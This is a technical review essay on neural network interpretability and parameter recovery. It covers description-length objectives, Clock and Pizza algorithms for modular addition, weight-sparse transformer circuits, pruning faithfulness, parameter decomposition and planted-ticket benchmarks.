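*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of description length that gradient descent can minimise. It gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The description length of a weight depends on how far its distribution is from one that many weights share, and this shared distribution can have several peaks. Weights that cluster tightly around a few common values have short descriptions, as simple fractions do in the other code.

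Some description-length objectives are provably asymptotically optimal for transformers. As the transformer's permitted size and depth grow, the shortest description of the data becomes at most a constant longer than the best one that uses any computable model. The constant does not depend on the data, but it can be large compared with a real dataset. The theorem also concerns the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach.

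Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A transformer with weights compiled from a hand-written program had a description length of about 870 bits and was always right, even on strings longer than those in the training set. A transformer trained from random weights on the same objective had a description length of about 2.8 million bits. It classified every training string correctly but only 60.4% of the longer ones, compared with 56.4% for a transformer trained in the ordinary way.

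The objective thus strongly favoured the exact network, but gradient descent did not find it. To see why, the researchers studied a smaller network that only had to copy its input. During training, the shared distribution collapsed to a single broad peak, so the weights had no separate common values to cluster around with little penalty. Premise 4 can therefore fail even when the objective correctly favours an exact solution over those that training finds.

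Prequential coding is another approach, and it avoids writing down the weights. It encodes each example using a network trained on the earlier ones, so the total code length includes the extra bits needed while the network is still learning and predicts poorly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess code length is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, measured relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce. This lets researchers assess ordinary trained networks, but weights that an algorithm reaches easily need not resemble the rule.

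### Many networks for modular addition

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The rule is completely known, and its only parameter is the modulus, which is 12 for a clock. Networks can still implement it in different ways.

Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the Clock algorithm and described an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the line gives the answer.

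The midpoint doesn't determine the sum when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of inputs, and three circles together did so for 91.4%.

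With a modulus of 59, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The Pizza score becomes weaker as a and b approach opposite positions. In a transformer with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores of each isolated circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger attention favoured Clock and wider layers favoured Pizza. Only 34.31% of their successful one-layer transformers met their criterion for circular arrangements at all.

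In the more recent *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that Clock and Pizza differ so deeply. They examined whole groups of neurons with the same frequency in hundreds of trained networks. Before the activation function, the first layer of neurons had nearly the same disc-shaped arrangement in both kinds of transformer, even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock arrangement does not arise naturally in practice. Their theorem assumes that each first-layer neuron adds one wave in a to one wave in b. Their experiments support this assumption, but a different kind of input layer produced a torus instead of a disc.

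*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that covers all these networks. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of plausible values, and the correct answer is the one that fits all the frequencies best. The scheme also works for a prime modulus such as 59, which can't be split into smaller factors.

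McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of separating the correct answer clearly from all the others. There are 29 possible frequencies and 118,755 ways to choose five of them. Different choices generally give different output scores, so no symmetry of the weights connects them. However, all the choices that clearly separate the correct answer give the same answers.

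The common scheme may follow from the rule itself. According to *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a network that has learned that the order and grouping of the numbers do not matter should arrange them along a closed helix. The rule would then explain the general shape of the solution but not the individual weights. Someone who recovered the weights of one such network would still have to work out which features result from the rule and which from the random starting weights.

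### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is closer to natural data, but physicists know the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that predicts planets' trajectories very accurately. To test whether its predictions relied on Newtonian mechanics, they gave it a small amount of data on a new task and observed how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate towards the correct forces, but this one did not. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits given numbers, to the model's force predictions and got a law that made no physical sense.

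Accurate prediction does not require forces. If a planet moves in a circle of radius r and completes an orbit in time T, its horizontal position can be written as

x = r·cos(2πt/T)

Someone who knows r and T can predict the planet's position indefinitely without any idea of gravity. Newton's law adds a connection between different orbits:

T² = 4π²r³/(GM)

Here M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Data on one orbit cannot distinguish a model that contains this law from one that contains only the circle. Data on many orbits could, but a model that handles each orbit separately may still be accurate.

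*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why forces did not emerge even with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens. It compares accurate predictions of this kind to Kepler's geometric account of orbits, which describes how planets move but not what makes them move.

Newton's law of gravitation is itself sparse. Given measurements of a planet's acceleration and the candidate terms 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³, sparse regression could select 1/r² and estimate GM. Premise 5 therefore holds for the formula, but the transformer predicted well without it. Vafa and colleagues could recognise the wrong force law because they knew the right one, but for most text and photographs there is no such law to compare with.

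## Whether the true weights are readable weights

Newton's law is both true and readable, but parameters can be true without being readable. Premise 6, that a person can read the recovered parameters, therefore needs separate evidence.

### Exact weights that explain nothing

Suppose training recovered every weight of one of Barth and von Petersenn's randomly drawn 751-parameter teachers. Someone with those weights could calculate the output for any input, but could explain it only by repeating the calculation. A random number generator produced each weight independently, so none has a purpose. Setting nine tenths of them to zero would shorten the calculation, but the remaining weights would still be arbitrary.

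Trained networks have more structure, but it is not apparent from their exact weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that its parts mix unrelated functions. Researchers who study the inside of a language model usually start with its exact weights, which are what parameter recovery aims to produce, and still have most of their work to do.

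Recovering the true weights can produce a readable network only if those weights are readable. The small network for strings such as aabb is readable because its one hidden unit keeps a count, but a teacher network with random weights is not.

### Pruning an image classifier

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, to test whether sparsity alone makes a network more readable. They used iterative magnitude pruning to remove 20% of the remaining weights at a time, and after each round they counted the units that detect a recognisable concept, such as a texture or a kind of object. For each unit, they compared the image regions where it was most active with the regions labelled with the concept. The unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the two regions' combined area.

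Pruning hardly changed the number of interpretable units until only 16.8% of the weights remained, after which the number fell along with the network's accuracy. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

This measure covers what a unit responds to but not how the network computes the response. If pruning removed weights evenly, a unit with 512 incoming weights would still have about 86 when 16.8% of the weights remained, too many for a person to trace through several layers. Later work has studied much sparser networks and measured their connections instead of single units.

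### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse transformers on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. Iterative hard thresholding uses the same step, but no recovery theorem covers a deep transformer. The network starts dense, and the number of weights allowed to be non-zero falls gradually during training. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again because the optimiser still computes its gradient. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The training data did not come from a teacher network, so there are no true weights to compare with the learned ones.

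To find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the next token must be one of two options. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers that all layers share. Each non-zero weight is an edge between two nodes. For each task, they trained an on-off switch for every node to achieve a low task loss with few nodes on. A node that is off is held at its average activation over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token.

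#### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must end with one, and likewise for single quotes. In one sparse model, the circuit for this task works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive after either kind of opening quote. A second neuron is positive after a double quote and negative after a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
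3. The head copies the value of the second neuron to the last token. A positive value raises the probability of a double quote, and a negative one raises that of a single quote.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. Its four central components have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

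#### Circuit size and its price

Circuits pruned from sparse models were about 16 times smaller, at any given task loss, than those pruned from dense models that predicted code equally well. A circuit's nodes were enough for the task when everything else was held at its average. Removing only those nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact sharply reduced performance on the task.

For a fixed total number of weights, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Widening the model while holding the number of non-zero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the same number of weights can then form more varied connections. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while preserving interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models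 of similar ability. In a summary of the work, Gao describes the main hope as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and considers it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way.

In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues tried to extend the results to dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the quote type and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

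### Whether a circuit describes the whole model

All these circuits come from pruned models, and a pruned model may work differently from the original. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) investigated this in two-layer sparse transformers trained on simple English stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than a dense one, though on one of three tasks the difference was small and not every sparse model had a smaller circuit.

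Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that should not exist. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the next word should be "she", but Drori required "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Without changing the remaining weights, pruning found about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the correct pronouns.

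Pruning can create a behaviour that the complete model lacks, because every deletion changes the output. Suppose four nodes add 3, −2, 4 and −5 to the score of a word, which cancel out. Deleting the two negative nodes raises the score by 7. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find combinations of deletions that produce many different behaviours.

Circuits for sensible tasks had related faults. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the complete model but averaged over all the words in the pruned model. The pruned model still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. In another circuit, a node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the complete one.

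The clearest failure was on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Every prompt that Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only the second rule and failed on those prompts. The data left the same kind of ambiguity as positive inputs do for 2·ReLU(x), but here it affected the explanation of a network rather than the network itself.

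These experiments do not show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, which would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. He later acknowledged that mean ablation may be more faithful. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

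There is also better evidence for one of the original circuits, which determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, a nested list that begins with two brackets averages 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40. A flat list averages 0.1 after 10 tokens, so no threshold is right for every length. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists. The unpruned model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because they used the circuit to correctly predict a surprising error, it probably describes what the whole model does on this task.

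Another commenter, who works on splitting trained weights into parts, proposed a stricter test for pruned circuits. An optimiser would search for the set of nodes outside the circuit whose deletion does the most damage. In the example with four nodes, a circuit that needs both negative nodes to be absent would fail if either one returned. The optimiser needs limits, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

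### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition applies this idea to networks that are already trained. It writes the weights as a sum,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and looks for parts that each do one job. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. They required the parts to add up to the original weights, each input to need as few parts as possible, and each part to be simple. "Sparse" has a different meaning here, since it is the use of the parts that is sparse, while a single part may have many non-zero weights.

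A part is simple if its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix computes one linear combination of its inputs and outputs the result along a fixed direction. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2) computes 3x₁ + x₃ and multiplies the result by (1, 2).

#### Toy models

One test used a small network that squeezes five numbers into two and then restores them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

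The matrix W has two rows and five columns. Most of the inputs are zero, and each column affects the output only when its input is nonzero, so the natural parts of W are its five columns. Standard matrix factorisations cannot find them, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts. Attribution-based decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, then trains the most influential parts to reproduce the output on their own. It found all five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between the parts and the true columns, but the parts were about 11% too short.

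The method needed careful tuning, including a guess at how many parts an input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the guess with random partial deletions. They split each matrix into rank-one pieces and trained small auxiliary networks to estimate how necessary each piece is for a given input, on a scale g from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

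m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 always remains whole, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. A penalty keeps the values of g low.

If two pieces cancel by adding 5 and −5 to an output, multiplying them by 0.3 and 0.8 leaves −2.5 instead of zero, so they cannot both pass as unnecessary. This is how the method avoids the problem that made pruning give misleading results. On four networks of the squeezing type, the average cosine was 1.000, and the lengths were right to within about 3%.

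In such tests, training produced the weights, and the researchers inferred what the "known" mechanisms should be. Another toy network, with 50 neurons, learned to compute 100 functions, y = x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues split its output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function. The later method found a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had been unsure which answer to expect, and they attribute the earlier result to a poor setting for the number of active parts.

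#### Language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model and added deletions that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. The decomposition has about 10,000 rank-one pieces, and predicting a token takes 205 of them on average.

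Many pieces have recognisable roles. One is active on the word "it", and another on forms of the verb "to be". Two others together make several attention heads attend to recent tokens, which would be hard to discover by studying each head separately.

The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. With only the necessary pieces active, the loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly one defines "necessary". The original model reached that loss after 8 to 12% of its training computation. Deleting only pieces marked as unnecessary can also break the decomposition. After 20 steps of searching for harmful deletions, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. At a divergence of 40.2, the model gives practically no probability to the tokens that the original predicted. Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider complete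 robustness desirable, because the search can exploit harmless noise, but they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

Repeated decompositions of this model use a similar number of pieces, but the pieces themselves are less stable. When the number of available pieces varied from half the usual number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that the count reflects the model and not the settings. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compares two decompositions from different random seeds and reports an average cosine of about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, between each piece and its closest match in the other run. For random directions in 768 dimensions, even the best match among a thousand would have a cosine of only about 0.12. The two runs therefore agree partly,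 but far less than in the toy models.

Part of the difficulty is that a matrix has many decompositions, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out. The paper argues that the weights alone do not determine which components the model uses, so it decomposes weights and activations jointly. This resembles premise 1, except that here the weights are fixed and their division into parts may not be unique.

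Vigouroux and Sharkey obtained more consistent results by decomposing only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs, such as the lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Runs from two random seeds then agreed closely. They applied the same method to a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the token tables, and found 248 pieces. They then swapped the output directions within two pairs of these pieces. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions for most other text barely changed.

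This is good evidence that the pieces store those associations, since the decomposition was not optimised for such an exchange. Memorised phrases are an easy case, though, and the method may miss a mechanism if the network contains a backup that does the same job. The model is also only about as large as the smallest GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves raise a more basic doubt about larger networks, which is whether ground-truth mechanisms exist at all outside toy models.

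### The network's mechanism and the data's

Even a perfect decomposition describes only the network, not the process that generated its training data, unless training has recovered that process. A perfect decomposition of the transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law would explain how it made those predictions.

The toy network with 50 neurons is a more detailed example. The data came from a simple rule, and the network did better than a baseline that computes 50 of the 100 functions correctly and leaves out the rest. It seemed to share its neurons among all 100. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident in the design. The path that carries the inputs around the neurons also mixes them slightly, which has the same effect as adding a term Mx to the targets. The network's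 advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared without it. The decompositions had linked each input to the right neurons, but this did not reveal why the network beat the baseline.

The choice of loss also affects which mechanism a network learns. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the mixing term and trained a similar network on the ReLU functions alone. The network still left out half of the functions when trained with the usual squared error, but it probably does share its neurons among the functions when errors are raised to the fourth power. A small calculation suggests why. Errors of 1 and 0 on two functions have a sum of squares of 1, while errors of 0.8 on both have 1.28, so squared error favours getting one function right and neglecting the other. The sums of fourth powers are 1 and 0.82, which reverses the preference.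 The same rule can thus lead to two different mechanisms, and a decomposition could describe either correctly.

Predicting when a model will fail requires knowing the network's own mechanism, including its mistakes. The bracket circuit is useful for this because it averages brackets, which Python does not do. Learning about the process behind the data also requires premises 1 to 5 to hold.

### What zeros cannot supply

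The nine edges of the quote circuit are readable partly because its inputs are familiar characters and its neurons represent things we can name. Nine random weights between unnamed quantities would be just as sparse but harder to interpret.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* measures how often single weights in sparse models are interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places. To test the description, they restored the weight only where the program applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and then only where it did not, which had to recover at most 25%. The program could also apply to no more than half of the text. One weight in a model from Gao and colleagues passed almost perfectly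 with the description "the token is *import* or *from*".

On fresh text, 15% of the non-zero weights in that model reliably passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Before the check on fresh text, even the dense models had scored 12 to 13%, so a plausible description is weak evidence until someone tests it on new data. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, though they were always higher for the sparse models. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. Some may have a role that depends on more than a few neighbouring tokens, which these programs could hardly express. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

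Sparse weights may not be the only way to get small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models describe computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations with few active units. A circuit with few neurons is easier to survey, but each neuron in a dense model still has hundreds or thousands of incoming weights.

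A preference for sparse explanations can favour a false one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied cross-layer transcoders, a popular kind of sparse replacement for a model's layers, on a toy model that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, matching the model's behaviour but misdescribing how the model produced it.

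A sparse network is readable only if its units stand for things a reader can name and the explanation of it has been tested on the complete network and on new inputs. Researchers can add the tests afterwards, but the ground truth must already contain the nameable units, because a training method that introduced them would no longer be recovering the true weights.

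## Evidence that tells recovery from approximation

A network can be accurate, sparse and readable and still have the wrong weights. To show that training has recovered the teacher's weights, a researcher needs a result that would probably have been different if the student had only approximated the teacher.

### Observations that fit both

A student network can have low test loss, closely match the teacher's curve, and be sparse and readable without having recovered the teacher's weights. Suppose the teacher is the cancelling tanh network described earlier with output weights of ±100, and the student is the one with ±50. On a plot 10 centimetres tall, their curves would be less than half a millimetre apart. If the labels contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, the mismatch would raise the student's test loss by at most 0.25%. The two networks are also equally sparse and equally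 easy to read, but two of the student's four weights are wrong by 50.

Poor results can still rule out recovery. A student has not recovered its teacher if its outputs are clearly wrong, or if it has twice as many non-zero weights as the teacher even after its duplicate neurons are merged.

### Tests against a known teacher

With a planted teacher, a researcher can compare the student's weights with the right ones. Six tests use this knowledge in different ways:

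| Test | If training recovered the teacher | If it found an approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the weights in normal form | As small as the noise allows | Often as large as for an unrelated network |
| Precision and recall of the non-zero weights | Both near 100% | At least one clearly lower |
| Agreement across random starts | Successful runs end with the same weights | They often end with different weights |
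| Accuracy far outside the training range | Stays high | Usually falls |
| Training that starts at the teacher | Stays close to it | May move to other weights that score better |
| Parameter error as the data grow | Halves with four times the data | Levels off above zero |

A distance is hard to interpret without a scale. Two unrelated networks with 72 standard normal weights each are typically about 12 apart, so a distance of 0.1 would suggest recovery and one of 10 would not. Sorting neurons by bias can pair the wrong ones, so it is safer to merge duplicates and then choose the pairing and signs that minimize the total distance. This also shrinks the distance between unrelated networks, so the comparison network needs the same treatment. In deep ReLU networks, a large distance may also come from a hidden symmetry.

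Precision is the share of the student's non-zero weights that are also non-zero in the teacher. Recall is the share of the teacher's non-zero weights that are also non-zero in the student. If a teacher has 40 non-zero weights, and 36 of a student's 50 non-zero weights are in the same positions, the student's precision is 72% and its recall is 90%. Choosing 50 of the student's 385 positions at random would give a precision of about 10%. Both scores depend only on which weights are non-zero, so they can be perfect even if every non-zero weight has the wrong value.

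Noise also limits these scores. *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization* (2023) proves that the best solution is probably close to a sparse teacher if the signal is strong enough. Its result on selecting the right variables requires the true weights to exceed a multiple of the noise level. A student that misses weaker weights may therefore be as accurate as the data allow.

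Agreement across random starts can be misleading because shared data can lead every run to the same wrong solution. Disagreement is also ambiguous because some runs get stuck. Sandbrink and colleagues found that the share of stuck runs depends on the teacher. The comparison should therefore include only runs with equally low losses.

Tests outside the training range can pass a network with the wrong weights or fail one whose weights are nearly right. The two cancelling networks have different weights, but both approach zero for large x, so their outputs agree at x = 1,000. A ReLU student with a slope of 2.001 instead of 2 is off by 10 at x = 10,000.

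Starting a student at the teacher's parameters is uninformative if the labels are noise-free and the loss has no penalty. The error is then zero on every example, so the gradient is zero and the student never moves. Adding noise, a penalty or a small initial displacement makes the test informative. Even then, a drift away from the teacher may be too small to matter, as the rebound may have been, or may show that another network scores better on the objective, as it did for some of the exact language networks. If the student stays near the teacher, training from a random start might still not reach it.

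Parameter error can stop shrinking because the data do not determine the weights or because training got stuck. A student initialized at the teacher's weights helps distinguish these cases. If its error keeps shrinking while the error of randomly initialized students does not, those students got stuck in training. This test is probably the hardest of the six for an approximation to pass by accident, provided the sample sizes cover a wide range.

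### Subnetworks hidden in larger ones

*Plant 'n' Seek* (Fischer and Burkholz, 2021) used planted solutions to test pruning methods. It starts from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random weights contains a small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that trains well on its own. A strong ticket works with its initial weights, while a weak ticket still needs training. For tasks that use photographs, nobody knows how small the smallest ticket is, so if a pruning method fails below some size, the method may be poor or no smaller ticket may exist.

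Very small strong tickets rarely occur by chance. Suppose a target neuron has three parameters, and a random neuron has to match each to within 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability of a match is about 0.1³, or one in 1,000, so a layer of 100 random neurons would contain one about 10% of the time. Matching a whole target network is less likely still, because every neuron in it needs a match.

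Fischer and Burkholz therefore planted the tickets themselves. Copying the target's weights into random positions would make them easy to spot, because a small network needs larger weights to produce outputs of the same size. Their procedure hides the target layer by layer:

1. For each target neuron, find the random neuron whose weights are most nearly proportional to the target's.
2. Replace its weights with the target's, divided by the best scaling factor.
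3. Multiply the corresponding weights in the next layer by that factor.

For example, if the target weights are (3, 4) and the random ones are (0.6, 0.9), the best factor is about 4.6. The planted weights are then (0.65, 0.87), which do not stand out from their neighbours.

The experiments used three small tasks, each with 10,000 slightly noisy examples: reproducing a single ReLU, classifying points into four concentric rings, and tracing a helix in three dimensions from one input. The large networks usually had five layers and a width of 100. For the ReLU task, any unbroken path through the network with only positive weights is a solution. A random path through five layers has a 1 in 32 chance of qualifying, so good tickets were plentiful.

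#### How far the methods fell short

The six methods were random pruning, magnitude pruning, three methods that score connections and remove the lowest-scoring ones (SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow), and edge-popup, which freezes the weights and trains a score for each.

When the first five methods pruned in a single step without training, none found a strong ticket. All five, including random pruning, found weak tickets for the ReLU and the rings as long as at least about 10% of the weights remained, but none found one for the helix. With 1% or less of the weights left, every method failed, often because it had removed a whole layer and no signal could pass through.

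Ten rounds of training and pruning helped SynFlow find a weak ticket for the rings that was as sparse as the planted one. On the ReLU and helix tasks, no method found a ticket with fewer than about 10% of the weights. Edge-popup found a strong ticket for the rings with half the weights left, and a gradual schedule reduced this to 10% with reasonable accuracy. It found no strong tickets for the other two tasks. Removing the noise from the ring data made little difference.

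In a larger test, Fischer and Burkholz pruned an image classifier to 1% of its weights, trained the remaining weights, and planted the result in a random network of the original size. Edge-popup could not find it. Fischer and Burkholz conclude that the limits come from the algorithms, since the networks did contain sparse solutions.

Failures to find a planted ticket are better evidence than successes. A method that returned the planted ticket would have matched its accuracy, so a much lower accuracy shows that the method did not find it. SynFlow's success shows only that it found a ticket of the right size and accuracy, because the scores do not measure how many of the surviving connections were planted. The newer planted tasks in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* also mainly compare outputs. Both sets of experiments would have tested support recovery if they had included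 precision and recall for the planted connections. The Expand-and-Cluster tests came closer to this because they compared the weights themselves.

### Known features in a model's activations

Researchers who study activations instead of weights have the same problem. Sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. An encoder estimates these strengths, and a decoder adds up the scaled directions to reconstruct the activations.

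Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that perfect reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths a and b that are never negative. An encoder could compute

z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a + 2b

and the decoder could then recover a as 2z₁ − z₂ and b as z₂ − z₁. The reconstruction is exact, but both units respond to both features. If only one feature is present at a time, allowing only one active unit would rule this solution out.

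Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. In one example, a single unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while a second unit is dead, meaning it never activates. Like a ReLU neuron that is off for every input, the second unit stays dead unless someone restarts it.

A readable label would not always reveal such errors. The theory also covers feature absorption, in which a unit that seems to mean "dog" responds to huskies and retrievers but not to border collies, because another unit responds to that breed instead.

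#### The benchmark

Tang and colleagues built artificial activations with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 16,000 units. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some unit's direction is above 0.95.

| Method | Features recovered | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 0% | 0.205 |
| Autoencoder that keeps only the k most active units | 84.9% | 0.983 |
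| Transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input | 23.6% | 0.838 |
| Crosscoder, which covers several sets of activations at once | 56.4% | 0.940 |

16,000 random directions would give an average best cosine of about 0.15, so the ReLU autoencoder did little better than chance by this measure. But the measure may be too strict, because it uses the encoder's directions. If the features a and b never occur together, units that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) can reconstruct them perfectly with the right decoder directions. The units' encoder directions are 45 degrees away from the features' directions, so neither feature would count as recovered on the benchmark.

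The recovery rate also leaves out precision, because it is a form of recall. A dictionary that finds 849 of 1,000 features has about 15,000 other units, and someone who didn't already know the true features could not tell which units to trust.

The benchmark also does not fully match the theory. Much of the analysis relies on an approximation whose conditions allow at most one active feature per input on average. In the benchmark, each feature is active in about 1% of inputs, so an input has about ten active features on average.

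Supplying some of the true directions during training raised recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6% for the autoencoder that keeps k units. On embeddings of real photographs, a similar step raised the score from 0% to 24%, but the "true" features there were averages over labelled classes, which are only a guess at what the model represents.

### When nobody knows the truth

Without a teacher, researchers can still train repeatedly and compare the results, or intervene on a network and check whether its output changes as predicted.

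Agreement between runs suggests that a feature does not depend on the random seed. The agreement is stronger evidence if the runs also differ in width, optimiser and training sample, because fewer shared causes could then explain it. Interventions and parameter decompositions show how the network works, but not how its training data arose.

#### Thousands of explanations for one network

Interventions may also fail to single out one explanation of the network. Suppose a network computes XOR, and one of its neurons outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron is an OR gate if outputs above 0.5 count as true and an AND gate if only outputs above 1.5 do, and both descriptions fit all four cases.

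Méloux and colleagues counted such possibilities in the six-neuron XOR network described earlier. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate assignments, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. To test a match, they replaced the activations of those neurons with values from a different input, made the same replacement in the formula, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

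There are several objections to reading these numbers as a general verdict on interpretability:

- Each sub-network ran with everything else deleted, and deletion can create behaviour that the complete network lacks. A stricter test would also require the excluded parts to have little effect.
- XOR has only four input combinations, which leaves a lot of freedom. When the same small network had to compute up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell.
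- They count the same formula in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with duplicate neurons could really contain both.

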